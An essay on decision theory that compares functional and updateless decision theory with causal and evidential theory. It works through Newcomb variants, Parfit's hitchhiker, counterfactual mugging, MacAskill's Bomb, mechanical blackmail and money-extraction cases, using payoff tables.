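|---|---|---|
| Accept if it passes, reject if it fails | $10 | $20 |
| Always accept | $0 | $100 |
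| Always reject | $100 | $0 |
| Reject if it passes, accept if it fails | $90 | $80 |

The first rule dominates the last, which uses the test backwards. Every rule except the last is admissible, including the two that ignore the test. Always accepting is best for an inspector whose prior probability that the batch is sound is above 8/9, and always rejecting is best for one whose prior probability is below 2/11.

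More generally, if there are finitely many states and a prior gives each of them positive probability, any rule that is best under that prior is admissible. A rule that dominated it would do better in some state with positive probability, and so would have a lower expected loss. The argument fails if the prior gives some state zero probability, because the dominating rule might do better only in that state.

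A partial converse also holds when there are finitely many states and the statistician may choose between rules at random. Every admissible rule is then best under some prior. Admissibility therefore excludes rules that are not best under any sensible prior, but it does not determine which prior to use.

### Why a predictor makes a difference

The inspector does not need to compare all four rules. She can wait for the result of the test and then decide what to do about it. To see why, write π(x) for the act that policy π assigns to observation x. The expected utility of the whole policy is

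EU(π) = Σ Σ P(s) × P(x | s) × u(π(x), s)

where the sums run over the observations x and the states s. The part of the total that belongs to one observation involves only the act that the policy assigns to that observation, so the agent can maximise each part separately. And since P(s) × P(x | s) equals P(x) × P(s | x), the best act for x is the one with the highest expected utility after she has updated on x. If the inspector begins with even odds, a pass makes her 82% sure that the batch is sound and a fail makes her 89% sure that it is faulty. She accepts in one case and rejects in the other, which is also what the best of the four rules tells her to do.

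An updateless agent therefore often behaves just like someone who updates. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each ball is drawn, the agent states the probability that it will be red, and her answers are scored with a logarithmic rule. To maximise her average score over all possible orders of the balls, she should always answer with the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. A Bayesian who updates on every draw gives the same answers.

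Predictors can break this agreement in two ways. They can make the probability of an observation depend on what the agent would do if she made it, so that P(x | s) becomes P(x | s, π). They can also make the payoff after one observation depend on what the agent would have done after another, as in the case of the two numbers. Either way, each observation's part of the sum may depend on the whole policy, so maximising each part separately may no longer produce the best policy.

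Comparing whole policies can be very laborious. Suppose an agent makes one of two possible observations in each of ten rounds and has two acts available each time. As *UDT1.01* counts them, she has 1,023 situations to plan for and 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits. The standard examples, however, are small enough to fit in a table.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take their main example from Gary Drescher (2006). Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave behind the $1,000 in box A. She is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do in that situation, whatever the agent's policy is, so "right" and "wrong" can serve as states.

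| Policy | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

An agent who always one-boxes gets nothing if the predictor is wrong, because she finds box B empty and still leaves the $1,000 behind. The policy in the first row avoids this loss and is otherwise just as good, so it weakly dominates always one-boxing. Likewise, always two-boxing weakly dominates the policy in the last row. The principle therefore requires the agent to take the $1,000 if box B is empty, which nobody disputes, but leaves open what she should do if box B is full.

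To compare the two policies, she needs to know the predictor's accuracy. If it is 99%, one-boxing only when box B is full has an expected value of $990,010, and always two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000. The conditional policy is better as long as the accuracy is above about 50.025%. This threshold is slightly lower than the one for the opaque box because an agent following the conditional policy still gets $1,000 if the predictor mistakenly leaves box B empty.

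Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict without comparing policies. They let q be the agent's probability that she would two-box if she saw an empty box, and vary only her response to a full one. The expected value is then $990,000 + $10 × q for one-boxing and $10,010 + $990 × q for two-boxing. (They misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) One-boxing is better whatever q is, so the agent, unlike Dai's copies, does not need to coordinate her two responses. Unusually, an agent who can see the million still counts the possibility that box B is empty.

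A causal or evidential decision theorist in this position takes $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and so follows the policy of always two-boxing. Schwarz agrees with this choice because two-boxing guarantees the agent $1,000 more. The FDT agent answers, as she does when she looks inside the opaque box, that if her policy were to take both boxes, she would probably not be looking at a million dollars.

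As in the opaque version, the list of states matters. "Full" and "empty" cannot serve as states, because the forecast depends on the agent's policy. If they could, always two-boxing would weakly or strictly dominate each of the other three policies. The policy causally affects the forecast only if she acquired it before the predictor examined her. In that case, even a causal decision theorist cannot hold the contents of box B fixed when comparing such policies.

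If the predictor is infallible, the right-hand column no longer applies. The top two policies then tie at $1,000,000, so an agent who is certain that the predictor cannot err has no reason to prefer either. She might adopt "always one-box", which the table shows is weakly dominated. Wald's condition on the prior excludes this situation. If she assigns even a tiny probability to an error, she has a reason to plan for an empty box.

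### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares say that one-boxing in this problem is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, should she pay?

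Both causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay, because by then paying only loses them $1,000. If they know in the desert that they will refuse, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver probably leaves them there. The payoffs below assume that the driver judges payers and refusers equally well.

| Policy | The driver is right | The driver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on reaching the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
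| Refuse on reaching the city | −$1,000,000 | $0 |

If we add $1,001,000 to every payoff, we get the first and third rows of the table for the transparent boxes. Adding a constant doesn't change which policies dominate or which has the higher expected value, so Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly right. But the hitchhiker has only two policies, because an agent the driver has abandoned has nothing left to decide. The two problems are equivalent once policy dominance removes the two policies that one-box when box B is empty.

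Neither of the hitchhiker's policies dominates the other. Refusing is better if the driver makes a mistake, since the hitchhiker then gets a free ride. If the driver's predictions are 99% accurate, the expected loss is $10,990 for paying and $990,000 for refusing.

Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this difference comes from how the stories are told. One draws attention to the money left in a box and the other to dying in the desert, and someone who refuses to pay also betrays the person who saved her. They conclude that we should not trust such intuitions much. But the moral difference is more than a matter of presentation. A person who thinks she ought to keep her promises has a reason to pay the driver that has nothing to do with predictions, and no similar reason to leave money in a box. Her intuition about the hitchhiker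 may therefore be reliable without being evidence about the boxes. To use it as evidence for one-boxing, we would have to ask whether someone who cared only about her own payoffs should pay, which is less obvious.

The cases may also differ in what the prediction tracks. A lie detector tests whether the agent is sincere when she makes her promise. If she sincerely expects to pay but changes her mind at the cash machine, there was no lie for the driver to detect. The parallel with Newcomb's predictor therefore requires an agent who knows in the desert what she will do in the city, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

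### Counterfactual mugging

In both of these problems, an agent who follows the recommended policy usually ends up better off. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov devised a case in which she is certain that following it will not make her better off. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. In the version that Dai uses, Omega asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega explains these rules and asks for the money. If the agent starts with $100 and Omega's predictions are perfect, her final balance is as follows.

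| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $0 | $10,100 |
| Refuse if asked | $100 | $100 |

How the coin lands does not depend on the agent's policy, so "heads" and "tails" are suitable states on any of the theories. Neither policy dominates the other. With a fair coin, the expected value is $5,050 for paying and $100 for refusing, so under UDT the agent pays. With these stakes, she would pay even if Omega were much less reliable, as long as a policy of paying made a favourable prediction more than one percentage point more likely.

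The recommendation depends on which probabilities the agent uses. Paying is the better policy if the probability of heads is below about 99%. The agent put that probability at 50% before the toss and puts it at 100% now. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential decision theorists would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand, but refuse when Omega asks for the money. Dominance does not determine which probabilities they should use. Neither does Wald's result, because each policy is best under some prior that gives both outcomes a positive probability.

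The choice of policy depends less on the prior in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent can reject two policies without using any probabilities, and almost any view of the predictor's reliability that fits the story settles the choice between the others. She can also see the million in front of her when she leaves the $1,000 behind. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays gets nothing in return, and she has to care about how she would have fared if the coin had landed the other way.

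An updateless agent also needs prior probabilities for the predictors she might meet. Suppose that before meeting Omega, she thought she was equally likely to meet a different predictor, who gives $10,000 on tails to people who would refuse such a request. The two possible rewards cancel out, so she should refuse and keep her $100. The usual verdict depends on the assumption that this second predictor was much less likely than Omega. That assumption is reasonable for an agent who has learnt something about how people and machines behave, but an agent who ignores her observations entirely cannot use what she has learnt to justify it. *UDT1.01* criticises discussions of UDT for putting a huge amount of information about the world into the description of the problem without explaining how the agent got it.

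The same article describes a problem that also arises for policy dominance. For any policy, however foolish, we can imagine an environment that rewards the agents who have that policy and punishes everyone else. If all these environments count as states, every policy does better than all its rivals in at least one state, so no policy dominates any other. An agent can use the principle only after she has ruled out most of the predictors she could imagine. The transparent boxes case rules them out by specifying that the predictor cares only about how she would respond to a full box.

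### Earlier theories that evaluate plans

Schwarz's distinction between choosable and implementable plans helps to classify the theories that came before FDT. A plan is *rationally choosable* if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all possible plans, and *rationally implementable* if the agent could rationally do what it says at each point where she has to act. Policy dominance tests whether a plan is choosable. The theories below all hold that an agent should sometimes carry out a good plan even though she would choose differently if she considered only the consequences of her present act, but they disagree about when.

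David Gauthier, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among their predecessors, evaluated courses of action. He argued in 1994 that an agent who has adopted one should continue with it if she can expect to do better than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test, because paying $1,000 in the city is better than dying in the desert. The person Omega asks for $100 fails it once the coin has landed heads, because she would be $100 better off if she had never planned to pay. Gauthier's test therefore distinguishes two cases that UDT treats alike.

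Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, which he developed in a 1990 book, also evaluates plans. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best at the outset and follows it because she chose it, even if she would prefer something else when the time comes. This explains why a hitchhiker who resolved in the desert to pay should do so. It offers less guidance to someone who encounters two full transparent boxes having never considered such a problem, because she has no earlier resolution to keep.

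Under Christopher Meacham's 2010 theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares also mention, an agent should follow the overall strategy she would have wanted to bind herself to, judged by her initial beliefs, even if she never actually resolved to follow it. This is very close to UDT, and it also recommends paying Omega. But an agent can assess the results of binding herself in more than one way. If she counts only the causal effects, she will still defect against a psychological twin whom nothing she could have done would have influenced.

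UDT avoids this result. Dai counts everything that follows logically from an output as a consequence of it, including what happens in any other program that always returns the same output for the same input. The agent's choice therefore has consequences for her twin even if they have never had any contact.

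## Can it be rational to choose an option known to be worse?

FDT sometimes requires an agent to choose an option although she knows that another would leave her better off. For example, when she sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box B, she must still leave behind the $1,000 in box A. She ends up rich in that case, so critics have looked for cases in which she ends up ruined or dead. In these cases, the option that is better before the agent observes anything is worse afterwards.

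### The principle of Guaranteed Payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a constraint that he thinks every plausible decision theory should meet. It says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and certain how much utility each option would give, should choose the option that gives the most.

This is the weakest dominance principle in the debate. The others depend on a disputed choice of states, but here only one state is left, so an option with a better outcome in that state has a better outcome in every state.

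Evidential decision theorists can accept Guaranteed Payoffs, because an agent who is already certain of the state learns nothing about it from her own choice. They cannot accept Ahmed's ban on acts known to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Schwarz finds that the simplest argument for two-boxing relies on this ban, which, unlike Guaranteed Payoffs, applies even when box B is opaque.

One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything she observes. MacAskill replies that an agent should be certain of her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover agents who are almost certain. The second reply is enough for the cases below, because a small doubt would not change which option looks better.

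### MacAskill's Bomb

In MacAskill's main example, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes Left she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she must pay $100 to take it. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to see which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulated agent chose Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so taking Left cannot earn her a useful reputation.

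Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. Once she has read the note, taking Left is as bad for her as losing D, while taking Right costs her $100. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take Right. Almost anyone would do the same, even if there were a 1% chance that the bomb was a dud, because the expected loss from Left would still be 0.99 × D.

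An FDT agent asks what would happen if her procedure output Left on seeing the bomb and the note. The simulation would then have chosen Left too, and the box would almost certainly have been empty. She therefore compares the options as they stood before the prediction.

| Policy | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0 | −D |
| Take Right | −$100 | −$100 |

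Neither policy dominates the other. If the predictor could not err, the right-hand column would drop out and Left would dominate. But then no agent who would take Left could find a bomb there, so nobody would burn. If the predictor can err, the FDT agent has only an expected-utility argument for Left, while her critics have a dominance argument for Right that considers only one state.

The policy of taking Left costs 10^−24 × D on average, so it is better if D is less than $10^26. That is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output, and anyone who crosses a road to save a few dollars seems to value her life at far less. (An agent who instead plans to take Right only if she sees a bomb would keep her $100 if the predictor wrongly left the box empty, which lowers the threshold by $100.) The two comparisons give opposite answers for every D between $100 and about $10^26.

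### Mechanical Blackmail

MacAskill uses Bomb as an objection, but Yudkowsky and Soares had already used a case with the same structure to support their theory. They adapted it from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and the blackmailer cannot stop the program herself once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just learned from a letter that the program is running.

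Once the agent has received the blackmail letter, she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so causal and evidential agents pay. An FDT agent instead compares the policies of paying and refusing, assuming that the blackmailer never overlooks someone who would pay.

| Policy | The blackmailer recognises refusers | The blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
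| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

In the original version the blackmailer is infallible, so a refuser never gets a letter and refusing dominates paying. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. Refusing now costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

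Refusing is the better policy as long as the error rate is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent would pay if the rate were "0.011%", but at that rate refusing would cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost an average of $1,100.

The same rule applies to Bomb and Mechanical Blackmail. If the agent can avoid a harm D by accepting a sure loss c, and the predictor's error rate is e, the policy of risking the harm is better when e × D is less than c. Once an error has happened, she compares only D with c. Errors are much more common in Mechanical Blackmail, where a rate of 0.0009 means that about one refuser in 1,100 gets a letter and loses $1,000,000.

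Schwarz discusses a blackmail case in which the victim can avoid ruin by paying just $1. He stipulates that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing sends no signal to future blackmailers. He thinks she would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that he cannot prove his view from premises both sides accept.

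### Could the agent be the simulation?

Some defenders of FDT appeal to the fact that the predictor in Bomb works by running a simulation. One commenter on MacAskill's critique argues that an agent who sees the bomb is almost certainly the simulation herself, given the probabilities in the story. If so, she harms nobody by taking Left and saves the real person $100.

The probabilities support this only for an agent who would take Left. Her simulation sees a bomb, but in reality she sees one only once in 10^24 cases, so if she is sure she will take Left, she can regard it as almost perfectly safe. An agent who would take Right almost always sees a bomb in reality as well, so she is about as likely to be the real person as the simulation. If she is sure she will take Right, she must think Left carries an even chance of death. The argument may reassure someone who already intends to take Left,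 but it gives nobody else a reason to take Left.

Another commenter points out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, the forecast does not depend on what the agent would do if it saw a bomb. FDT then recommends Right, and there is no conflict.

If the simulation does see a bomb, a selfish agent could reason that if she is the simulation, she will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice can't matter to her, whereas if she is real, she will burn if she takes Left. She would therefore take Right. According to this commenter, an updateless agent cannot be selfish in this way, because her utility function ranks whole histories of the world and does not mark which person in them is her. She has to care about her copies as much as about herself. The commenter sees this as a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly do have such selfish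 values. Someone replies that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. But she has not bound herself, and the first commenter does not see why she should act as if she had.

A critic can avoid these questions by removing the simulation. A July 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, does this in a version called Bomb*, where the predictor uses some unspecified method to forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. (LessWrong is an online forum where much of the work on FDT and UDT first appeared.) Bomb* also replaces the $100 fee for taking Right, since the last person in the universe would have little use for the money. An agent who takes Right instead sets off a glitter bomb and spends hours cleaning her living room. One could still insist that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself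 conscious, but this is a lot to assume in defence of a decision theory.

A reader similarly replied to Schwarz that the blackmail victim might be only a hypothetical version of herself. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

### Should the earlier odds still count?

Demski defends Left more directly. He thinks we should judge a choice by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, including the predictor's error rate. On this view, someone who objects to Left because of the bomb is like a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then says it was irrational to bet. Another commenter compares the objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

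But the gambler and the passengers chose before the bad news, whereas the agent in Bomb chooses after it. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that her plane will crash. That passenger should not board on the grounds that most flights land safely. An FDT agent would agree, because nobody's forecast of her choice at the gate affected the plane. The analogies therefore add little to the claim that the bomb depends on the agent's procedure, and her critics dispute that claim.

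The commenter who mentions the plane also gives a better example. A predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. If she calls it correctly, she can claim $2, and if not, she owes $1. She can back out if she loses, but the predictor pays winners only if he predicts that they would have paid up after losing. Suppose she has lost. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar. But an agent with a policy of backing out earns nothing, because the predictor will not pay her when she wins, while an agent with a policy of paying up earns 50 cents on average. The case resembles counterfactual mugging, but with the stakes of an ordinary bet.

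MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities leads to absurd results. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, he says, she should choose avocado. Demski replies that the right comparison is between policies, and that by her earlier probabilities the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. With no predictor involved, she would make the same choice if she updated on the taste.

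Demski puts the disagreement in game-theoretic terms. In a decision problem drawn as a branching tree, a strategy is optimal if no other has a higher expected payoff from the start. It is *subgame-optimal* if it also makes the best choice from each later point in the tree, however unlikely the agent is to get there. According to Demski, FDT recommends the optimal strategy and causal decision theory recommends the subgame-optimal one. In these terms, Guaranteed Payoffs requires subgame-optimality only where the agent has no uncertainty left. That makes it easier to accept than a requirement of subgame-optimality everywhere, but it still applies to the agent in front of the bomb.

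### How much depends on the case being rare?

An agent who would take Left almost never finds a bomb there, and Demski thinks her decision should give that outcome correspondingly little weight. Another commenter suspects that Bomb exploits a bias unrelated to FDT. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 but had a one in 10^24 chance of burning them to death, even though they take greater risks every day. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps raising the error rate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and one of taking Right costs $100. Taking Left then sounds much less mad, but an agent who does so after seeing the fine still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

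The verdict in Bomb also requires the agent to be extremely confident in the predictor. Suppose that before the prediction she thought there was a one in a billion chance that the predictor was guessing at random. A policy of taking Left would then lead her to a bomb about once in two billion cases, and would be better only if D were below $200 billion. If her initial suspicion were one in a million, the limit would be $200 million. An FDT agent who valued her life highly might therefore take Right in any realistic version of the case. This makes the recommendation less alarming in practice, but a critic can always replace death with a harm small enough that FDT still recommends Left.

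The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the objection in June 2026, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He thinks the rarity of the case is irrelevant, because the agent knows exactly what will happen when she chooses. Defenders of FDT have told him it is unfair to say she burns "for no benefit", since she is better off being disposed to take Left. He replies that she gets no benefit from taking Left now.

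He also describes a case in which the terrible outcome is common. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg. The predictor wakes her if he predicts that she would, and otherwise leaves her asleep. His predictions are 99.9% accurate, and waking is very good for her. According to FDT, once she has been awake for thirty years, she should cut off her leg.

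Calling the case rare is no defense of this recommendation, because almost every agent who follows it wakes up and eventually loses a leg. An FDT agent can reply that decades of life are worth the loss of a leg. Her situation is much like that of Parfit's hitchhiker, with losing the leg in place of paying the driver. But she has made no promise, and nobody loses anything if she keeps her leg, so the case lacks the moral reasons that might explain why people would pay the driver. The recommendation is much harder to accept without those reasons, which suggests that they explain some of the appeal of paying. It may also be harder to accept partly because most people would rather lose $1,000 than a leg.

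### Can a theory keep both?

No theory can require an agent to follow both Guaranteed Payoffs and the best policy in every case, because in Bomb they require her to take different boxes. Defenders of Guaranteed Payoffs must therefore reject some attractive policy verdicts. Several commenters on MacAskill's critique point out that, under the principle, Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay once she is in the city. Defenders of FDT must reject a claim that seems just as obvious: an agent who knows what each of her options would bring about has all the information she needs to choose between them. Demski would accept a version of the principle for agents who are certain before they observe anything, but this version does not apply to Bomb or the other disputed cases.

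MacAskill proposes judging acts and dispositions separately. His *global causal decision theory* applies the causal standard to anything we might evaluate, including acts, rules and kinds of person. He allows that defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person she is. Likewise, he thinks a blackmail victim with the letter in her hand should pay, even if she would have been better off as someone who refuses. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* draws the same distinction more bluntly, claiming that nobody denies one-boxers do better on average, but that decision theory is about which act is rational.

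This approach keeps Guaranteed Payoffs for acts, but its verdicts about policies are no longer advice to someone deciding what to do. Demski thinks the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should recommend the best acts. A causal theorist can answer that this holds in ordinary cases, but that we should not expect it to hold when someone rewards a disposition to act badly.

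The commitment theory in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* also separates the two questions. It invites the reader to resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who keeps this resolution behaves like an FDT agent, but need not believe that it is rational to take Left. The essay describes her in front of the bomb, weeping and reaching for Right but unable to take it. If she really cannot take it, Right is not one of her options, and taking Left does not violate Guaranteed Payoffs. If she can, she needs a reason to keep a resolution that is about to kill her, and the only one the essay offers is loyalty to her past self. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be this resolute, including the idea that she may follow a beneficial method of deliberation even when it goes against her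 present preferences.

As with a commitment to one-boxing, a causal decision theorist would see a point in this resolution only if the agent made it before the prediction. According to the essay, this timing requirement hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough to distinguish someone who will make such a resolution from someone who already follows FDT.

Schwarz would change what the agent wants. A proud victim who would rather be ruined than submit gets more utility from refusing, so Guaranteed Payoffs itself requires her to refuse, and blackmailers who know this leave her alone. Similarly, twins who care about each other will cooperate. This is an attractive account of why people resist threats, but it does not reproduce all the verdicts of theories that evaluate policies. Schwarz says that such an agent would still take both transparent boxes,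 though he thinks situations like this practically never arise. Pride would not give her a reason to follow the recommended policy in Bomb either, because she has nobody to defy there.

Gauthier's test, under which an agent keeps to a plan only if she can still expect to do better than if she had never made it, is a compromise. Like the hitchhiker, the woman who must cut off her leg passes, because without her plan she would probably never have woken up. The agent in front of the bomb fails, because she would have lost only $100 if she had planned to take Right. The blackmail victim also fails, because she would have lost only $1,000 if she had planned to pay. An agent who follows this test violates Guaranteed Payoffs only when she has already gained more from her plan than she now loses by keeping to it, which seems the easiest kind of violation to defend. But a good predictor can foresee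 which plans she will abandon, so she will almost always find a bomb in Left and have to pay $100, and blackmailers will have good reason to write to her.

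## Do causal decision theorists end up following dominated policies?

A causal decision theorist never knowingly chooses a causally dominated act, but her choices at different times can together form a plan that another plan strictly dominates. Something similar can happen to anyone whose preferences change foreseeably. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, imagines someone who gets an orange juice every morning. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but she knows that tomorrow she would pay 10 cents to switch back. If she makes both payments, she gets the juice she would have had anyway and is 20 cents poorer. Each payment suits her preferences at the time, but she would have been better off in every state making neither.

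The causal agent's problem is that she assesses a choice differently when she looks ahead to it than when she is about to make it, even though her tastes stay the same.

### Replacing causal decision theory

Suppose a predictor will scan a causal decision theorist's brain on Friday, and on Saturday she will face Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. Before the scan, she would want to bind herself to one-boxing, because doing so could still influence the prediction. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she would pay up to $979,000 on Thursday to bind herself, but nothing after the scan.

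The same reasoning applies to CDT as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, according to CDT, an agent who can change how she makes decisions should stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. If she makes this change on Thursday, she will take one box from a predictor who scans her on Friday but both boxes from one who scanned her on Wednesday, even if the two sets of boxes look the same and arrive together.

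Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a defect, because they reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of rational choice endorses. They report that the causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce accept the inconsistency as rational. A theory that recommends its own replacement isn't necessarily mistaken, since almost any theory would tell an agent to abandon it if someone offered her a large enough prize.

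But the causal agent also pays to commit to something she could do for free. Suppose the commitment costs $1, and the predictor is equally accurate about people who have committed and people who have not.

| Plan | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 for the commitment and take one box | $999,999 | −$1 |
| Pay nothing and take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The plan of paying nothing strictly dominates the plan of paying. The causal agent pays anyway, because she knows that if she were free on Saturday, causal dominance would require her to take both boxes. An FDT agent takes one box without paying. Yudkowsky and Soares call buying commitments one at a time "inelegant, expensive, and impractical".

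### An offer of two boxes

The agent who pays for the commitment still expects to end up with nearly a million dollars. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, look for cases in which a causal agent loses money that she could have kept by walking away. In their first case, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both believe that his predictions are 75% accurate, and she cannot randomise in a way that he can't predict. The table shows what she gains or loses.

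| | He predicted box 1 | He predicted box 2 | He predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The box she buys contains money only if the seller mispredicted her choice, so she loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An evidential decision theorist therefore buys nothing, and so does an FDT agent if the seller's prediction depends on her decision procedure.

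The causal agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Buying nothing is worth $0, so she buys a box.

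Resolving to refuse does not help her. If she is sure she will buy neither box, she must think there is a 75% chance that both are full, so buying one of them looks worth at least $1.62. If she is sure she will buy box 1, box 2 looks worth at least $1.25. Once she has paid for a box, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

No row of the table dominates another, so an agent could refuse both boxes without violating causal dominance. The instruction to buy comes from the causal formula for expected utility, as does the refusal to buy Ahmed's coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a modified causal theory in which the agent considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box then looks too likely to be empty, so she buys neither. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more under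 every distribution.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. If they are right, it refutes the theory's formula, and a two-boxer who relies only on causal dominance can accept this.

### How predictable must the buyer be?

The seller can profit even if he predicts the buyer only slightly better than chance, so a causalist who doubts that anyone could predict her well may still lose money. With a $3 prize, he must be right more than two-thirds of the time, but a smaller prize lets him profit with less accuracy. If his accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the prize must be between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 51% accuracy, for example, he could put $2.02 in a box. Some purchase would then have a causal expected utility of at least one cent, but the buyer would lose about one cent on average.

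People are often more predictable than this, even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves. It had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, it is completely predictable to a seller who has its source code.

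If the buyer had a coin whose result the seller could not predict, she could use it to choose a box and gain at least 50 cents on average. But a causal agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin, because a toss cannot be worth more than the better of the two boxes. If she breaks ties alphabetically, the seller can still profit. Some causal agents might always randomise when two options tie, so Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she tosses a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause her to lose her dollar, so she does not randomise, and the original argument applies again.

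### Paying to avoid tomorrow's choice

The buyer in the single offer loses money only on average, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will withdraw the offer if she pays him 20 cents. He has not tried to predict whether she will pay, and she cannot commit on Monday to a choice for Tuesday.

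The causal agent knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she gets the chance. She also knows that whichever box she buys will probably be empty, so she expects to lose 25 cents on average. She therefore pays the 20 cents, and would pay any fee below 25 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer's figures for both cases are correct.

The plan of refusing both offers would have left her 20 cents better off than paying, whatever the seller predicted. This comparison doesn't depend on whether dominance requires the states to be causally, probabilistically or subjunctively independent of what she does, which is the usual point of dispute, because a plan that always yields $0 dominates one that always yields −$0.20 under any of these requirements.

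Yet neither the choice she makes nor the one she expects to make is causally dominated. On Tuesday, no option dominates another. On Monday, letting the offer go ahead might gain her $2 or lose her $1, so neither paying nor refusing is better in every state.

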